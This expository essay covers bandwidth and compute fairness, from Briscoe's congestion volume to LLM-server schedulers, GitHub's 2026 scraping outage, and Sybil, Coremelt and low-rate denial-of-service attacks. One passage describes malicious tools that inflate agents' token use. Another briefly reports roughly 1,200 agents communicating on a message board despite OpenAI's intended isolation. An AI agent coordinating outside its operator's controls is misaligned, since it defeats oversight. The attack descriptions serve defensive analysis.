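In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), Bob Briscoe, an engineer at the British telephone company BT, attacked the idea that a network is fair when every flow gets the same rate. A flow is a transfer of data between two programs, usually over one connection. People expect fairness between persons, institutions and companies, which security specialists, Briscoe noted, call principals. He saw no reason why flows should have equal rights. He compared equal flow rates to giving out food rations in boxes of equal size, regardless of how many boxes each person gets or how often. Anyone can get more capacity by opening more flows or keeping them open for longer.

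His example of unfairness over time is a refugee camp where bread arrives one loaf at a time. Each loaf is shared equally among the people in the queue, but one man joins every queue while the others come only once, so he ends up with far more bread than anyone else. A router that looks only at the present moment can't detect a sender who does the same with bandwidth. Keeping a record of what each flow has received doesn't solve the problem, because a sender can drop an identity with a bad record and start again under a new one.

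Briscoe also thought that rate was the wrong thing to share. A bit of a text message may be worth billions of times as much to its sender as a bit of video, so equal rates don't bring equal benefits. They don't reflect equal costs either. Once a network exists, extra traffic costs nobody anything until a link is congested, and from then on it displaces other people's traffic. Briscoe measured this harm by congestion volume:

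congestion volume = sending rate × fraction of traffic lost × time

In his example, two users send 200 and 300 kilobits a second into a link that can carry 450, so the link drops 10% of the traffic. After half a second, the first user has caused 10 kilobits of congestion and the second 15. A huge download that runs at night over an uncongested link causes none. Splitting traffic among more flows doesn't reduce a user's total, because the measure counts bits regardless of flow. If the second user divides her traffic among 30 flows, each causes half a kilobit and the total is still 15.

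A congested router already discards packets roughly in proportion to each sender's rate, so routers wouldn't need to identify senders. The internet provider would monitor the customer's own line, add up the congestion that all of the customer's traffic causes, for instance over a month, and slow the customer down once the total passes an allowance. Briscoe stressed that customers could go on paying a flat fee. The sender's provider can't currently see this total, because signs of congestion appear at the receiving end. Briscoe therefore proposed a protocol called re-ECN, in which the sender marks its packets with credit for the congestion it expects, and the credit decreases along the path.

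He took the theory from the mathematician Frank Kelly, who showed in 1997 that, under certain assumptions, users who are charged for the congestion they cause choose rates that maximise the total benefit to all users. They would choose max-min shares only if they all valued bandwidth identically and valued a very high rate hardly more than a very low one. An institution could still apply other ideas of fairness internally. For example, a university could buy an allowance and divide it equally among its students.

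Briscoe's criticism of equal flow rates is stronger than his case for the alternative. Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, agreed with most of Briscoe's argument but objected that internet providers maximise profit, so they would rather favour their most profitable customers than share out costs.

In the follow-up *Problem Statement* (2008), Briscoe, Moncaster and Burness compared people who browse the web with programs that share files unattended. A browser typically opened two connections and transferred data 1 to 10% of the time, while a file-sharing program could use dozens or hundreds of connections and was active nearly all the time. They estimated that heavy users put 100 to 25,000 times as much traffic through a congested link as light ones. These are rough figures from the file-sharing networks of the time, but an agent that works all night on fifty connections is much more like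 the file-sharing program than the person browsing. Briscoe and colleagues added that most of the heavy users did not intend to be unfair and had just chosen software that downloaded faster.

### The defence of rough fairness

Floyd and Allman (2008), in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, responded by defending the existing approach. Simple best-effort traffic is ordinary Internet traffic, which doesn't rely on special treatment by the network or on permission to enter it. They argued that rough equality between flows is an acceptable goal for such traffic, though not necessarily the best one. Simple best-effort traffic requires almost nothing of routers and only simple contracts. It had worked for 20 years, for everything from email to video, and gave all users a reasonable chance of some bandwidth. They knew of no reports of frequent collapse or intolerable unfairness,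 and recalled Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others.

They disagreed with Briscoe about what is fair as well as what is practical. They saw nothing wrong with giving the same rate to a user who is online for ten hours as to one online for ten minutes. They also doubted that most people want a network where "you get what you pay for", since users with more money could starve users with less of capacity. They expected Briscoe's scheme to be hard to introduce because it needs changes to routers, policing at both ends of a connection, and new contracts between providers.

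Floyd and Allman conceded that there was no agreed definition of a flow and that nothing in the network enforced equality between flows. Most of the limits that existed were in users' software. The web standard recommended that browsers keep no more than two connections open to a server, and the home edition of Windows XP allowed five simultaneous peer-to-peer connections.

They were right about deployment. Briscoe's proposal expired as an individual draft and never became an Internet standard, and the Internet kept working. But their defence assumed that most traffic would keep using similar, cautious congestion control. According to Brown and colleagues, Google, Amazon, Spotify and others now use BBR for much of their traffic, and BBR takes more than its share of bandwidth when competing with ordinary TCP. Also, 20 years of experience with people who open a few connections each doesn't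 show what happens when one user can cheaply run a thousand programs.

Scott Shenker, who helped to invent the finish-number method, also persuaded Briscoe to write his attack on equal rates. In the 2024 Brown paper, Shenker and his co-authors accepted that flows have no right to bandwidth, but kept the queues. They argued that the real benefit of fair queueing is isolation, which stops an aggressive sender from taking capacity from a cautious one. They proposed giving each paying customer a share based on its contract and letting the customer divide that share among its flows. In one test, a stream's bandwidth typically differed from its intended share by 51% when no network on its path used the scheme, by 17% when one did, and by 7% when four did. They acknowledged that the scheme isn't ready for use across the Internet.

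### A thousand agents, one principal

Suppose three principals use the same overloaded service, which serves its queues in turn. A company runs 1,000 agents through one access key, each with one connection, all working on a single task, such as comparing the prices in a catalogue. A developer runs one agent that spreads its requests over eight keys and 1,000 connections, also for a single task. A traveller runs one agent with one key and one connection, and has given it eight separate errands. If every queue always has requests waiting, the shares depend entirely on what the service counts:

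| One queue per | Company | Developer | Traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Key | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Agent | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Task | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Principal | 33% | 33% | 33% |

All five rules are max-min fair between the units they count, but they differ in how easily someone can create more units. Opening more connections takes almost no effort. A service issues its own keys and can limit them, but only if it can tell when two accounts belong to the same principal. Agents are hard even to define, since one agent can start others to handle parts of its work, and the server receives only their requests. A task is whatever the agent declares it to be, so an agent that gains by splitting one errand into ten will do so. Requests also differ in how much work they cause, which matters especially on servers that run language models.

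Counting principals comes closest to what people mean by fairness, and it gives the company in the example a reason to restrain itself, because its thousand agents would wait mainly for one another. The company could decide which agents go first, much as Brown and colleagues would let customers divide their own bandwidth. But a service often can't see the principal. Muse agents act for many people and reach websites from cloud infrastructure, so a rule that treated Meta as one principal would give all of those people a single share. Demers and colleagues had the same difficulty with the file server. Principals also differ in how much they legitimately need, so a hospital that looks up drug interactions for 500 patients can reasonably ask for more than one person does.

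Briscoe's measure would avoid some of these choices. A service could count each request against its principal's allowance according to the work it takes and how overloaded the service is at that moment. The company could then run its thousand agents at night, when the service isn't overloaded, without using any of its allowance, while the same work at noon might exhaust it. Dividing the work among more agents wouldn't change the total.

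However, this measure only prevents a principal from gaining by splitting its traffic within one account. If every new account comes with a free allowance, a principal with a thousand accounts has a thousand allowances. Briscoe could largely set this problem aside because his customers paid for a physical line and would have had to pay for a second line to get a second allowance. On many websites, opening a second account requires only another email address.

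## Sharing a language-model server among agents

An AI agent may visit a given website only once, but it calls a language model at every step. Many agents share the servers that run these models. The company operating a server usually bills each account for its use, so it sees every request and knows which account sent it. This makes a model server a good place to try fair queueing, but the method has to change because a request to a language model has no fixed size.

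### Why a request is a poor unit

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and are unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket. The server reads the whole input in one pass, which is fast because a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many input tokens at once. It then writes the output one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it, so an output token takes more server time than an input token. A fair-queueing router uses each packet's length to decide when to send it, but the full length of a request to a model server is unknown until the model stops writing.

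The server's capacity also varies with the length of the texts it processes. A single request would leave most of a GPU idle, so the server processes many requests together in a batch. For each request, it keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text at each step. The cache grows with every token the model generates. When texts are long, fewer requests fit in memory, and the server completes less work per second.

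An agent often can't send its next call until the last one has returned, because the input to each call includes the results of earlier ones. If an agent makes 100 calls in a row and each waits three seconds in a queue, the task takes five minutes longer. While the agent uses tools between calls, for instance to search the web or run a program, the server either keeps the agent's cache in memory that other agents could use, or discards it and has to process the text again later.

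### How ordinary work fills the memory

When memory runs out, the server evicts a request, discarding its cache and restarting the request later. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) shows that evictions can go on indefinitely without any surge in demand. Serving software commonly admits a new request whenever it fits into memory at that moment, without leaving room for the caches to grow.

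Suppose a server's memory holds 24 tokens, and every request has two tokens of input and needs three of output. Each request takes up 3 tokens of memory in its first step, 4 in its second and 5 in its third, then finishes. Ideally, the server has two requests at each stage, which fill the memory exactly, and two finish at every step. But if the memory is empty and the server admits all it can, it starts eight requests at once. At the next step they need 32 tokens, so the server evicts two. One step later the remaining six need 30, and it evicts another 1.2 (the model treats requests as divisible). The other 4.8 finish together and empty the memory, and the server admits eight more. It completes an average of 1.6 requests per step instead of two, a loss of 20%, although its memory is full at every step.

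The server drifts into this cycle even from a nearly balanced start. A finished request frees five tokens and a new one takes only three, so a small cluster of completions lets in a larger cluster of new requests, which later finish together. For identical requests, the paper proves that almost every starting state ends in the worst cycle. As in Nagle's congestion collapse, the system is busy redoing work, although no sender has repeated a request.

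The loss approaches 50% when outputs are much longer than inputs. Agents usually send long inputs. For 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the paper's formula gives a loss of only about 2%. But the formula leaves out the work of rereading an evicted request's input, so the real loss is probably larger. In a detailed simulation with 512 input tokens and 100 to 250 output tokens, the server evicted requests 2,232 times. Admitting at most five new requests per step prevented all evictions and raised throughput by 28.3%.

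Mixing requests of different lengths also helps, because they finish at different times. In a test on two real GPUs, one GPU served outputs of 5 and 10 tokens and the other served outputs of 6 and 12. Each GPU evicted about 400 requests. When both GPUs served all four lengths, evictions fell to 9 and throughput rose by 30.5%. Many copies of one agent, all writing answers of similar length, are therefore probably harder to serve than agents whose answers vary in length.

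### Counting tokens

Many providers limit requests per minute, which treats a 50-token question and a 50,000-token document alike. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, adapted fair queueing to count tokens instead. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total for each client:

counter = input tokens + 2 × output tokens

The server keeps a counter for each client that totals its input and output tokens, with a weight for each type. The weights follow OpenAI's prices at the time, and an operator can choose others. Whenever the batch has room, the server takes the next request from the waiting client with the lowest counter. It adds the input tokens to the counter at once and the output tokens as the model writes them, so it doesn't have to know the output length in advance. If each request from one client adds 2,000 units to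 its counter and each request from another adds 200, the server handles about ten of the second client's requests for each of the first's.

As in fair queueing, clients cannot save up turns while idle. When a client returns, the scheduler raises its counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. Otherwise, the returning client would have a very low counter and could shut out everyone else until it caught up.

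Sheng and colleagues proved that, under their scheduler, the service received by two clients who always have requests waiting never differs by more than a fixed amount, however long they compete. On their test server, which had room for 10,000 tokens, that amount is 40,000 units of service. No scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a limit less than half as large.

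They also replayed requests from a public chatbot site, treating each of the site's 27 models as a client. With a limit of five requests per minute for each client, the server processed 340 tokens a second, against 779 with the counter. Raising the limit to 30 increased throughput to 747, but heavy clients then delayed the others almost as much as they would with no limit. An operator who uses a request limit must therefore choose between fairness and throughput.

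Tokens are still an imperfect measure. *Equinox* (2025) argues that equal token counts can be unfair when one client sends many short requests and another fewer long ones, and proposes separate counters for user experience and hardware use. The Virtual Token Counter also has a problem with agents, because it balances service between clients from moment to moment, while an agent's user cares about when the whole task is finished.

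### Fairness over a whole task

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, compare the time an agent's model calls take on a shared server with the time they would take if the agent had the server to itself:

slowdown = (waiting time + running time) / time alone

The time that the agent spends using tools doesn't count. A long task and a short one can both have a slowdown of 3, so the measure doesn't penalise an agent for having a hard task. But slowdown also rises when the server is simply busy, even if everyone gets an equal share. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply it by the share the agent was due:

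normalised slowdown = fair share × slowdown

If four agents share one GPU, each agent's fair share is a quarter of it, so a task that takes 10 minutes alone should take 40. If it takes 60, its slowdown is 6 (60/10) and its normalised slowdown is 1.5 (60/40). A normalised slowdown above 1 means the agent has received less than its fair share, and a value below 1 means it has received more. When the number of agents changes, the calculation uses the fair share at each moment.

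Each task gets an equal share of the server's capacity and divides that share among any helper agents it starts. An agent therefore gains nothing by splitting its work among ten helpers when the server is full, but a user who submits ten separate tasks still gets ten shares.

Nobody can observe how long a task would have taken alone while it is sharing a server. Lee and colleagues estimate this by measuring beforehand how long single requests of various lengths take, then adding up the estimated times as the agent makes its requests, without having to predict what it will do next. In tests on recorded agent sessions, the estimates were off by less than 2% on average and by 4.2% at worst.

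Lee and colleagues then measured where the unfairness comes from. Requests in a batch advance together, so one with a very long text slows down the rest. In a test where half the agents had 16,000 tokens of text and half had 176,000, the normalised slowdown was 19 to 24% higher for the agents with less text. When every agent had 96,000 tokens, the two groups had similar slowdowns. A ten-second wait also matters more to a one-minute task than to an hour-long one.

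Keeping an agent's cache in memory while the agent uses a tool makes the server more efficient but less fair. For 100 recorded agents, this reduced the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0. But at the 99th percentile, which only 1% of agents exceed, it rose from 6.6 to 10.7, because some agents waited a long time for memory that idle agents were holding.

The router that assigns agents to GPUs can also move the delay elsewhere instead of removing it. One policy limited how many agents could have their text in memory at once, which sped up the agents it admitted but left others waiting to be admitted. Another used the Virtual Token Counter to alternate between agents. At high load, this switching pushed caches out of memory, and rereading the text slowed the other agents.

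Lee and colleagues' own scheduler, Duru, scores agents by their normalised slowdown. Both the router and the individual GPUs serve the waiting agent with the highest score first. If that agent's text doesn't fit into memory, they skip it and try the next, so that memory doesn't go unused. A skipped agent could wait forever, so once its score reaches 1, the router admits it even if that exceeds the memory limit. The router then pauses agents that are using tools until memory use is back within the limit. A lower threshold makes Duru admit skipped agents sooner, but if the threshold is too low, the server evicts so many caches that both fairness and throughput can get worse.

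The Duru scheduler was tested on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs with three models and three sets of recorded agent sessions, at loads that needed roughly 1.3 times the available cache memory. Compared with a recent scheduler that limits agents by memory use, Duru reduced the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown by 44.4% on average (a geometric mean over 15 combinations). The slowdown fell by 13.8% to 79.5% in 14 combinations. In the fifteenth, fairness got worse because the agents kept sending long new inputs, and processing these slowed the generation of other agents' output. Changing the order of service can't prevent this. Throughput across the combinations was between 91.8% and 127.4% of the other scheduler's.

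The typical agent slows down slightly. The ratio of the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown to the median fell by 46.7% on average, slightly more than the 99th percentile itself fell. Together, the two averages imply that the median rose by about 4%.

Fairness can get worse as an operator adds GPUs, because agents tend to stay with the GPU that holds their cache, and some GPUs end up with too many agents. In simulations with up to 256 GPUs, Duru cut the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown by as much as 87.2%. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of GitHub Copilot traffic, Duru used 76 GPUs on average, and 97.4% of tasks finished their model calls within five times the time they would have needed alone. With NVIDIA's standard router, which used 89 GPUs on average, 93.4% of tasks did so.

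### A traffic controller on the client's side

Users who rent access to a model can't change how the provider schedules requests, but they can coordinate their own agents. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on April 15, 2026, in which 11 coding agents shared one Anthropic access key. Three crashed when their connections failed, after using about 45,000 tokens each. Those tokens were wasted, because an agent that crashes mid-task loses what it has worked out so far.

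HiveMind is a program that passes the agents' requests on to the provider. It limits how many requests are in progress at once and adjusts the limit by additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD), as TCP does. It raises the limit by half a request at a time while the average response time is below a target, and halves it when responses are too slow or a request fails. Its circuit breaker stops all requests for ten seconds if at least half of the last 20 have failed. HiveMind also reads the provider's messages about remaining allowance, gives each agent a token budget, and retries failed requests with backoff and jitter, so that a failure only delays the agent.

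Agyemang and colleagues tested it with simulated agents and a simulated provider:

| Simulated load | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 10 agents, sudden delays | 100% | 0% |
| 11 agents, modelled on the real incident | 73% | 18% |
| 20 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 20 agents, lower rate limit and random errors | 100% | 10% |
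| 50 agents | 100% | 0% |

The comparison overstates HiveMind's benefit, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error that reached them, whereas many client libraries retry automatically. In the real incident, only 27% of the agents failed, not 73%. Agyemang and colleagues argue that separate retries would cause a retry storm, but they didn't test this.

An experiment using the scenario with 11 agents tested which parts of HiveMind matter. Seven agents failed without retries, one failed without AIMD and the circuit breaker, and none failed without the initial limit on requests in progress. Two agents had failed in the main test of the complete system, so a difference of one agent means little. The experiment gives good evidence for retrying requests centrally and hardly any for AIMD. A trial with real models on local servers couldn't settle the question, because those servers queued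 the requests themselves and no agent failed with or without HiveMind.

### Shorter answers under load

A language-model server can also relieve congestion by reducing the computation each request needs. *BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes BeLLMan, a Microsoft controller that signals the model to write less when the server is busy.

BeLLMan measures the time between output tokens, which rises before long queues form. When this delay passes a threshold, BeLLMan estimates each answer's normal length and adds to the prompt an instruction to write a summary in an exact number of words. That number is 5% below the estimate at first and up to 20% below it as the delay grows. Larger models follow such instructions fairly closely.

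Reddy and colleagues tested BeLLMan by requesting summaries of research papers from a server that became overloaded at 2.4 requests a second. They sent it 2.5 a second for about a minute and a half. BeLLMan reduced the total time per request by up to a factor of eight. During the congested period, the server completed 19% more requests and used about 25% less energy. The typical answer was 8% shorter, and a comparison by another model showed almost no difference in content from the normal answers.

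A small cut had a large effect because the load was just over the server's capacity. If the work is roughly proportional to the output, making answers 8% shorter raises capacity from 2.4 to about 2.6 requests a second, which is enough to keep up. The maximum cut of 20% would raise it only to 3, and when Reddy and colleagues raised the peak request rate to 3.5, queues formed again. They also advise against shortening code, which is much of what agents write.

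### Requests made expensive on purpose

An attacker can overload a model server without sending it any requests, by making other people's agents do more work. Agents read web pages, documents and tool output, all of which become part of the input to later calls. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied malicious tools that draw an agent into a long series of calls. Earlier attacks made the model write one very long answer, which a limit on answer length stops. In a long series of calls, each answer stays within that limit. The agent still completes its task correctly, so its user may not notice the attack before being billed. The attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times and took up 35 to 74% of the GPU's cache memory.

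A limit on requests per minute is a weak defence when each request can become much larger. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a token quota in *Bounded Autonomy*. The operator divides a task into fixed steps beforehand and gives each step a token budget, based on what similar tasks used when nobody was attacking. Before each call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted answer. If the budget can't cover the call, the gateway doesn't send it. Otherwise, it returns any unused tokens after the call.

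The budget belongs to the step of the task, so an agent can't renew it by retrying, restarting or changing its name. A separate reserve, which all the steps share and nobody can refill, lets an interrupted step try again from its last confirmed state.

Without an attack, the agents used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed 76% of tasks, with or without the quota. When a tool returned a huge amount of useless text, agents without the quota used up to 912,800 tokens, five times as many. With it they used between 201,000 and 219,000, and their success rate was at most 6 percentage points lower. In another attack, useless text accumulated over several calls. When this attack was strongest, the quota reduced use from 274,700 tokens to 212,800, but it also lowered the success rate from 57% to 43%, because the attack had used up part of the budget that the agents needed for their work.

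Like rate limits, cost-based quotas don't cap the total load. Chen and colleagues' version also requires the operator to know the steps in advance. That is realistic for customer service but much less so for an agent that plans its own research.

### Who sees the traffic

Most of these methods need one operator who sees all the traffic. The Virtual Token Counter runs on a single server that can identify which client sent each request, but a customer who opens ten accounts gets ten counters. Duru needs control of the router, the serving software and the GPUs, as well as information about which calls belong to the same task. BeLLMan was designed for a company that runs both the application and the server, because it rewrites the prompts. Chen and colleagues assume that no model or tool call can bypass their gateway.

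HiveMind needs less, but it can monitor only the agents on one machine that share one API key. If a thousand customers each ran a copy, every copy would have to infer the provider's load from delays and errors, much as TCP senders infer congestion on a network. Agyemang and colleagues didn't test whether the copies would end up sharing the provider's capacity fairly.

Even a provider that sees every call to its model can't see the load on the websites that agents visit between calls. Duru doesn't manage that load and may add to it, since an agent that gets its answers sooner also sends its next search sooner.

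## GitHub's search overload of April 2026: 600,000 addresses

Most websites try to control automated load by limiting how much each client can request. On April 27, 2026, such limits failed to protect GitHub, a site where many programmers store code, review changes and track bugs. More than 600,000 network addresses sent it search requests over about four hours, and at the worst point up to 65% of some kinds of search failed.

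GitHub (2026) reported that anonymous scraping, "crafted to avoid our public API rate limits", had saturated the load balancers that distribute requests among its search servers. The scraping made up 30% of the day's search traffic, concentrated in four hours. If the other 70% had arrived evenly over the day, those four hours would have included about 12% of the day's traffic from other users, so the scrapers would have sent two and a half times as many searches as everyone else. The real ratio was probably lower, because the outage began during the American working day.

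Many GitHub pages use the search system to build their lists, so the failure also affected people who weren't searching. GitHub's status log for that day (GitHub, 2026) shows problems with automated tests, software packages, bug reports and code reviews within 40 minutes of the start. GitHub's engineers noticed the failing searches after six minutes but were still looking for the root cause two hours in. Their monitoring had not classed the extra scraping as a risk, and they discovered its role only while trying to end the outage. They added load balancers, tuned them and blocked the scrapers, and had the problem under control a little over five hours after it began.

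GitHub has not said who sent the traffic. In the days after the outage, its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote that the outage was "likely due to a botnet attack", meaning an attack from a group of computers controlled without their owners' knowledge. The later report calls the traffic scraping, and neither account attributes it to AI agents. Fedorov also wrote that agents had sharply increased the use of GitHub since December 2025, and that the company now had to design for 30 times its current scale. But much of that growth was in new repositories and proposed code changes, which require an account, whereas the April scrapers were anonymous.

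### Why the limits didn't cap the total

According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, an anonymous client can send the site's programming interface 60 requests an hour, counted by network address, with stricter limits for searches. A client that logs in can send 5,000 an hour. GitHub had revised its anonymous limits a year before the outage because of increased scraping (*Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests*, 2025).

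GitHub hasn't explained how the scrapers avoided the limits. Each address may have stayed within its allowance, or the scrapers may have requested ordinary web pages, which don't count toward the limits on the programming interface. But 600,000 addresses could overload most services even if every one of them obeyed a strict limit. If *N* identities each send *r* requests a second, the service receives *N* × *r*. To keep the total within its capacity *C*, the service needs

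*r* ≤ *C* / *N*

GitHub generally allows anonymous clients one request a minute. At that rate each, 600,000 addresses send 10,000 requests a second. The table shows how low the per-address limit would have to be to protect a server that can complete 100 requests a second.

| Identities | Total at one request a minute each | Highest safe limit per identity |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 a second | 10 a minute |
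| 6,000 | 100 a second | 1 a minute |
| 60,000 | 1,000 a second | 1 every 10 minutes |
| 600,000 | 10,000 a second | 1 every 100 minutes |

Where new identities are free, *N* has no upper bound, so the safe limit falls toward zero. Lowering the limit also hurts honest users more than scrapers. If a site cuts its limit to a tenth, a person who was using her full allowance loses nine tenths of it, while a scraper can keep making the same number of requests by using ten times as many addresses.

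GitHub gives each logged-in account 83 times the anonymous allowance, so about 7,200 accounts could send the same 10,000 requests a second without exceeding their limits. Requiring a login therefore makes such an overload harder only if 7,200 accounts are harder to get than 600,000 addresses.

A service can also cap the total number of requests it accepts and refuse the rest. This keeps the server working, but it doesn't protect ordinary users' requests unless the server can tell them apart from the others. Suppose ordinary users send 80 requests a second and scrapers send 200 to a server that can complete 100. If the server refuses requests at random, 64% of the ordinary users' requests fail. Serving the addresses in turn has the same weakness as the fair router, where one sender posed as eleven, because each scraping address gets its own turn.

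GitHub has since added controls that let it restrict anonymous traffic as a whole to protect registered users. Such a limit works no matter how many addresses the traffic comes from, but it also shuts out honest users who don't have an account. Anonymous traffic was still causing trouble on November 9, 2026, when GitHub opened an incident titled *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users*. Those users could have been scrapers, agents or people.

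### What Douceur proved

Limits per identity would work much better if a service knew which identities belonged to the same party. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard this is to find out. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a system might keep a file on three computers in case one fails or cheats, but the extra copies give no protection if the three are really one computer under three names. Douceur called forging identities a Sybil attack.

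His mathematical model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives within a known time and that attackers can't break the cryptography. However, no central authority vouches for anyone, and the computers can learn about one another only through messages. Cryptography can prove that an identity is the same one as yesterday, but not that two identities belong to different computers.

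Without an authority, a computer has to test newcomers itself or accept the word of others. The only direct test is to set the newcomers a task that one computer couldn't do for all of them, such as solving a separate puzzle for each identity within a time limit. Douceur proved that this test has two weaknesses:

- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 50 puzzles in time, and so pass as 50 participants.
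- If the newcomers don't all take the test at the same moment, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities.

Storage is a partial exception to the second weakness. A computer can require each newcomer to store a large amount of data and then repeatedly request samples of it, which catches an attacker who has reused the space. But the test has to fill most of an honest participant's storage, which leaves little room for useful work.

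Relying on others to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If a computer accepts any newcomer that ten accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can exploit this rule if honest computers test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest computers, the attacker can present one identity to the first ten, another to the next ten, and so on, and end up with 100 identities that each have ten honest computers to vouch for them.

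Douceur concluded that identities are reliably distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number who are faulty. He thought no large system could meet these conditions. The open web does not meet the first, because its clients range from old phones to data centres.

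If a trusted issuer gives each party exactly one identity, none of the three conditions is needed, and nobody has to measure resources or coordinate tests. But the issuer then has to ensure that each party gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way to do this. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow. The issuer also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

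The issuer doesn't have to be perfect for rate limits to work. If it limits each person to three identities, nobody can get more than three allowances. A price on each identity or request would also limit *N* to what an attacker can afford. Verified identities don't have to reveal a person's name to the website, as long as the issuer prevents duplicates.

Douceur also warned that a system can depend on an issuer without its designers noticing. For example, a system that recognises computers by their network addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. He illustrated the danger with IPv6, the newer Internet protocol, whose planned privacy feature would weaken those organisations' central control. A per-address limit like GitHub's depends on the same control, because it works only while addresses are hard to collect in large numbers.

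### Real machines with a common plan

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities. Colluders are separate parties who coordinate, so an issuer that checks identities perfectly would still admit all of them. It would also admit a crowd of ordinary users, who don't coordinate at all.

The GitHub traffic shows that the answer also depends on what the issuer certifies. If Fedorov's first guess was right, many of the addresses may have belonged to real computers with different owners. An issuer that certified computers would have accepted them all, while one that certified whoever controlled them would have counted a single party.

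Agents can also start to coordinate against their operator's intentions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents were communicating on a message board, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

*The Coremelt Attack* (Studer and Perrig, 2009) shows how colluding computers can defeat defences against flooding. Most defences of the time tried to block unwanted traffic. In a Coremelt attack, the attacker's computers send data only to one another, so none of the traffic is unwanted by its recipient. The attacker chooses a major link, finds out which pairs of these computers communicate across it, and has those pairs exchange enough data to fill it. The victims are other people whose traffic needs the same link.

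The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of computers, so 1,000 computers form 499,500 pairs, and each pair needs to send very little traffic. Yang, Hespanha and colleagues (2018), who later modelled the attack, note that every source can stay well below the detection threshold while the link fills up.

Studer and Perrig tested the idea on a simulated Internet of about 30,600 networks, based on a map from January 2009. They placed the attacking computers where earlier outbreaks had infected real ones. They had little information about the capacity of the major links, so they tried several assumptions. Under the assumption they considered most realistic, about 400,000 computers, each sending 128 kilobits a second, could congest any one of the ten best-connected networks.

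The attack congested fewer other networks when the attacking computers were more widely scattered. When they were distributed like the machines infected by the Code Red worm of 2001, which were in 4,746 networks, ten separate attacks on the ten networks congested six others in total. The total rose to 71 when the computers were distributed like a botnet found in 720 networks.

These results depend heavily on the assumed capacities. When Studer and Perrig made each network's capacity proportional to its number of neighbours, attacks of any reasonable size failed because smaller networks along the way became congested first. The simulation also left out ordinary traffic. Home connections and major links have both become much faster since 2009, but the way the attack avoids defences doesn't depend on their speed.

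Studer and Perrig considered four kinds of defence and found none of them sufficient:

- **Tracing** finds the computers that sent the data, but nothing distinguishes them from ordinary users.
- **Permission schemes** give priority to traffic that the recipient has approved, and the attacking computers approve one another's.
- **Puzzles** make sending data more expensive, but they would slow down everyone who uses the link.
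- **Fair queueing** depends on what counts as one sender. If 1,000 attacking computers on each side of a link exchange data, they form a million pairs, and a router that gives every pair an equal share leaves an ordinary pair about a millionth of the link.

Demers and colleagues knew of this weakness in counting pairs, but noted that a source exploiting it would get no useful work done. That doesn't deter an attacker who only wants to cause congestion. Grouping traffic by the routers where it enters and leaves the core of the Internet works better. It protects users unless their traffic shares both routers with the attackers' traffic.

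A service that carries messages between agents could be overloaded in the same way without an attack. If each of 10,000 agents sends every other agent one message an hour, perhaps to negotiate prices, the service has to carry nearly 28,000 messages a second. A rate limit on each pair of agents would have no effect, and every message might be useful to its recipient.

### Bursts at the wrong moment

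An attacker can also do great damage with little traffic by choosing when to send it. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, showed how to exploit the way TCP senders back off after losing packets. When a sender loses several packets at once, it usually stops and waits for its retransmission timer to run out. The recommended minimum wait was one second. An attacker can fill the router's queue with a burst lasting a tenth of a second, which makes the sender lose packets and wait. If another burst arrives just as the sender tries again, the sender loses more packets and waits again.

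For bursts that come every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least one, the sender can use at most this fraction of the link:

usable fraction = (*T* − 1) / *T*

The sender can still use 80% of the link if a burst comes every five seconds, half if one comes every two seconds, and almost none if one comes every second. Senders all stop and restart together if their timers have the same minimum, so one series of bursts can slow many of them.

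Kuzmanovic and Knightly tested this on real networks in Switzerland. A computer in Lausanne sent bursts of 10 megabits a second, each lasting a tenth of a second, toward a computer in Zurich that was downloading a large file. With one burst every 1.1 seconds, the attack averaged only 0.9 megabits a second, but it cut the download speed from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits a second.

Neither of the defences they examined stopped the attack. The first, a router that identifies and restricts senders with high average rates, missed the bursts because it measured over longer periods. Measuring over shorter ones would have penalised many honest senders whose traffic also comes in bursts. The second defence had every sender choose its minimum wait at random. If the waits vary between 1 and 1.5 seconds, many senders together can still use only about a third of the link during a well-timed attack. Ke, Chen and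 colleagues (2016) studied a version in which many computers coordinate their bursts, which can harm ordinary users far more than conventional flooding of a link.

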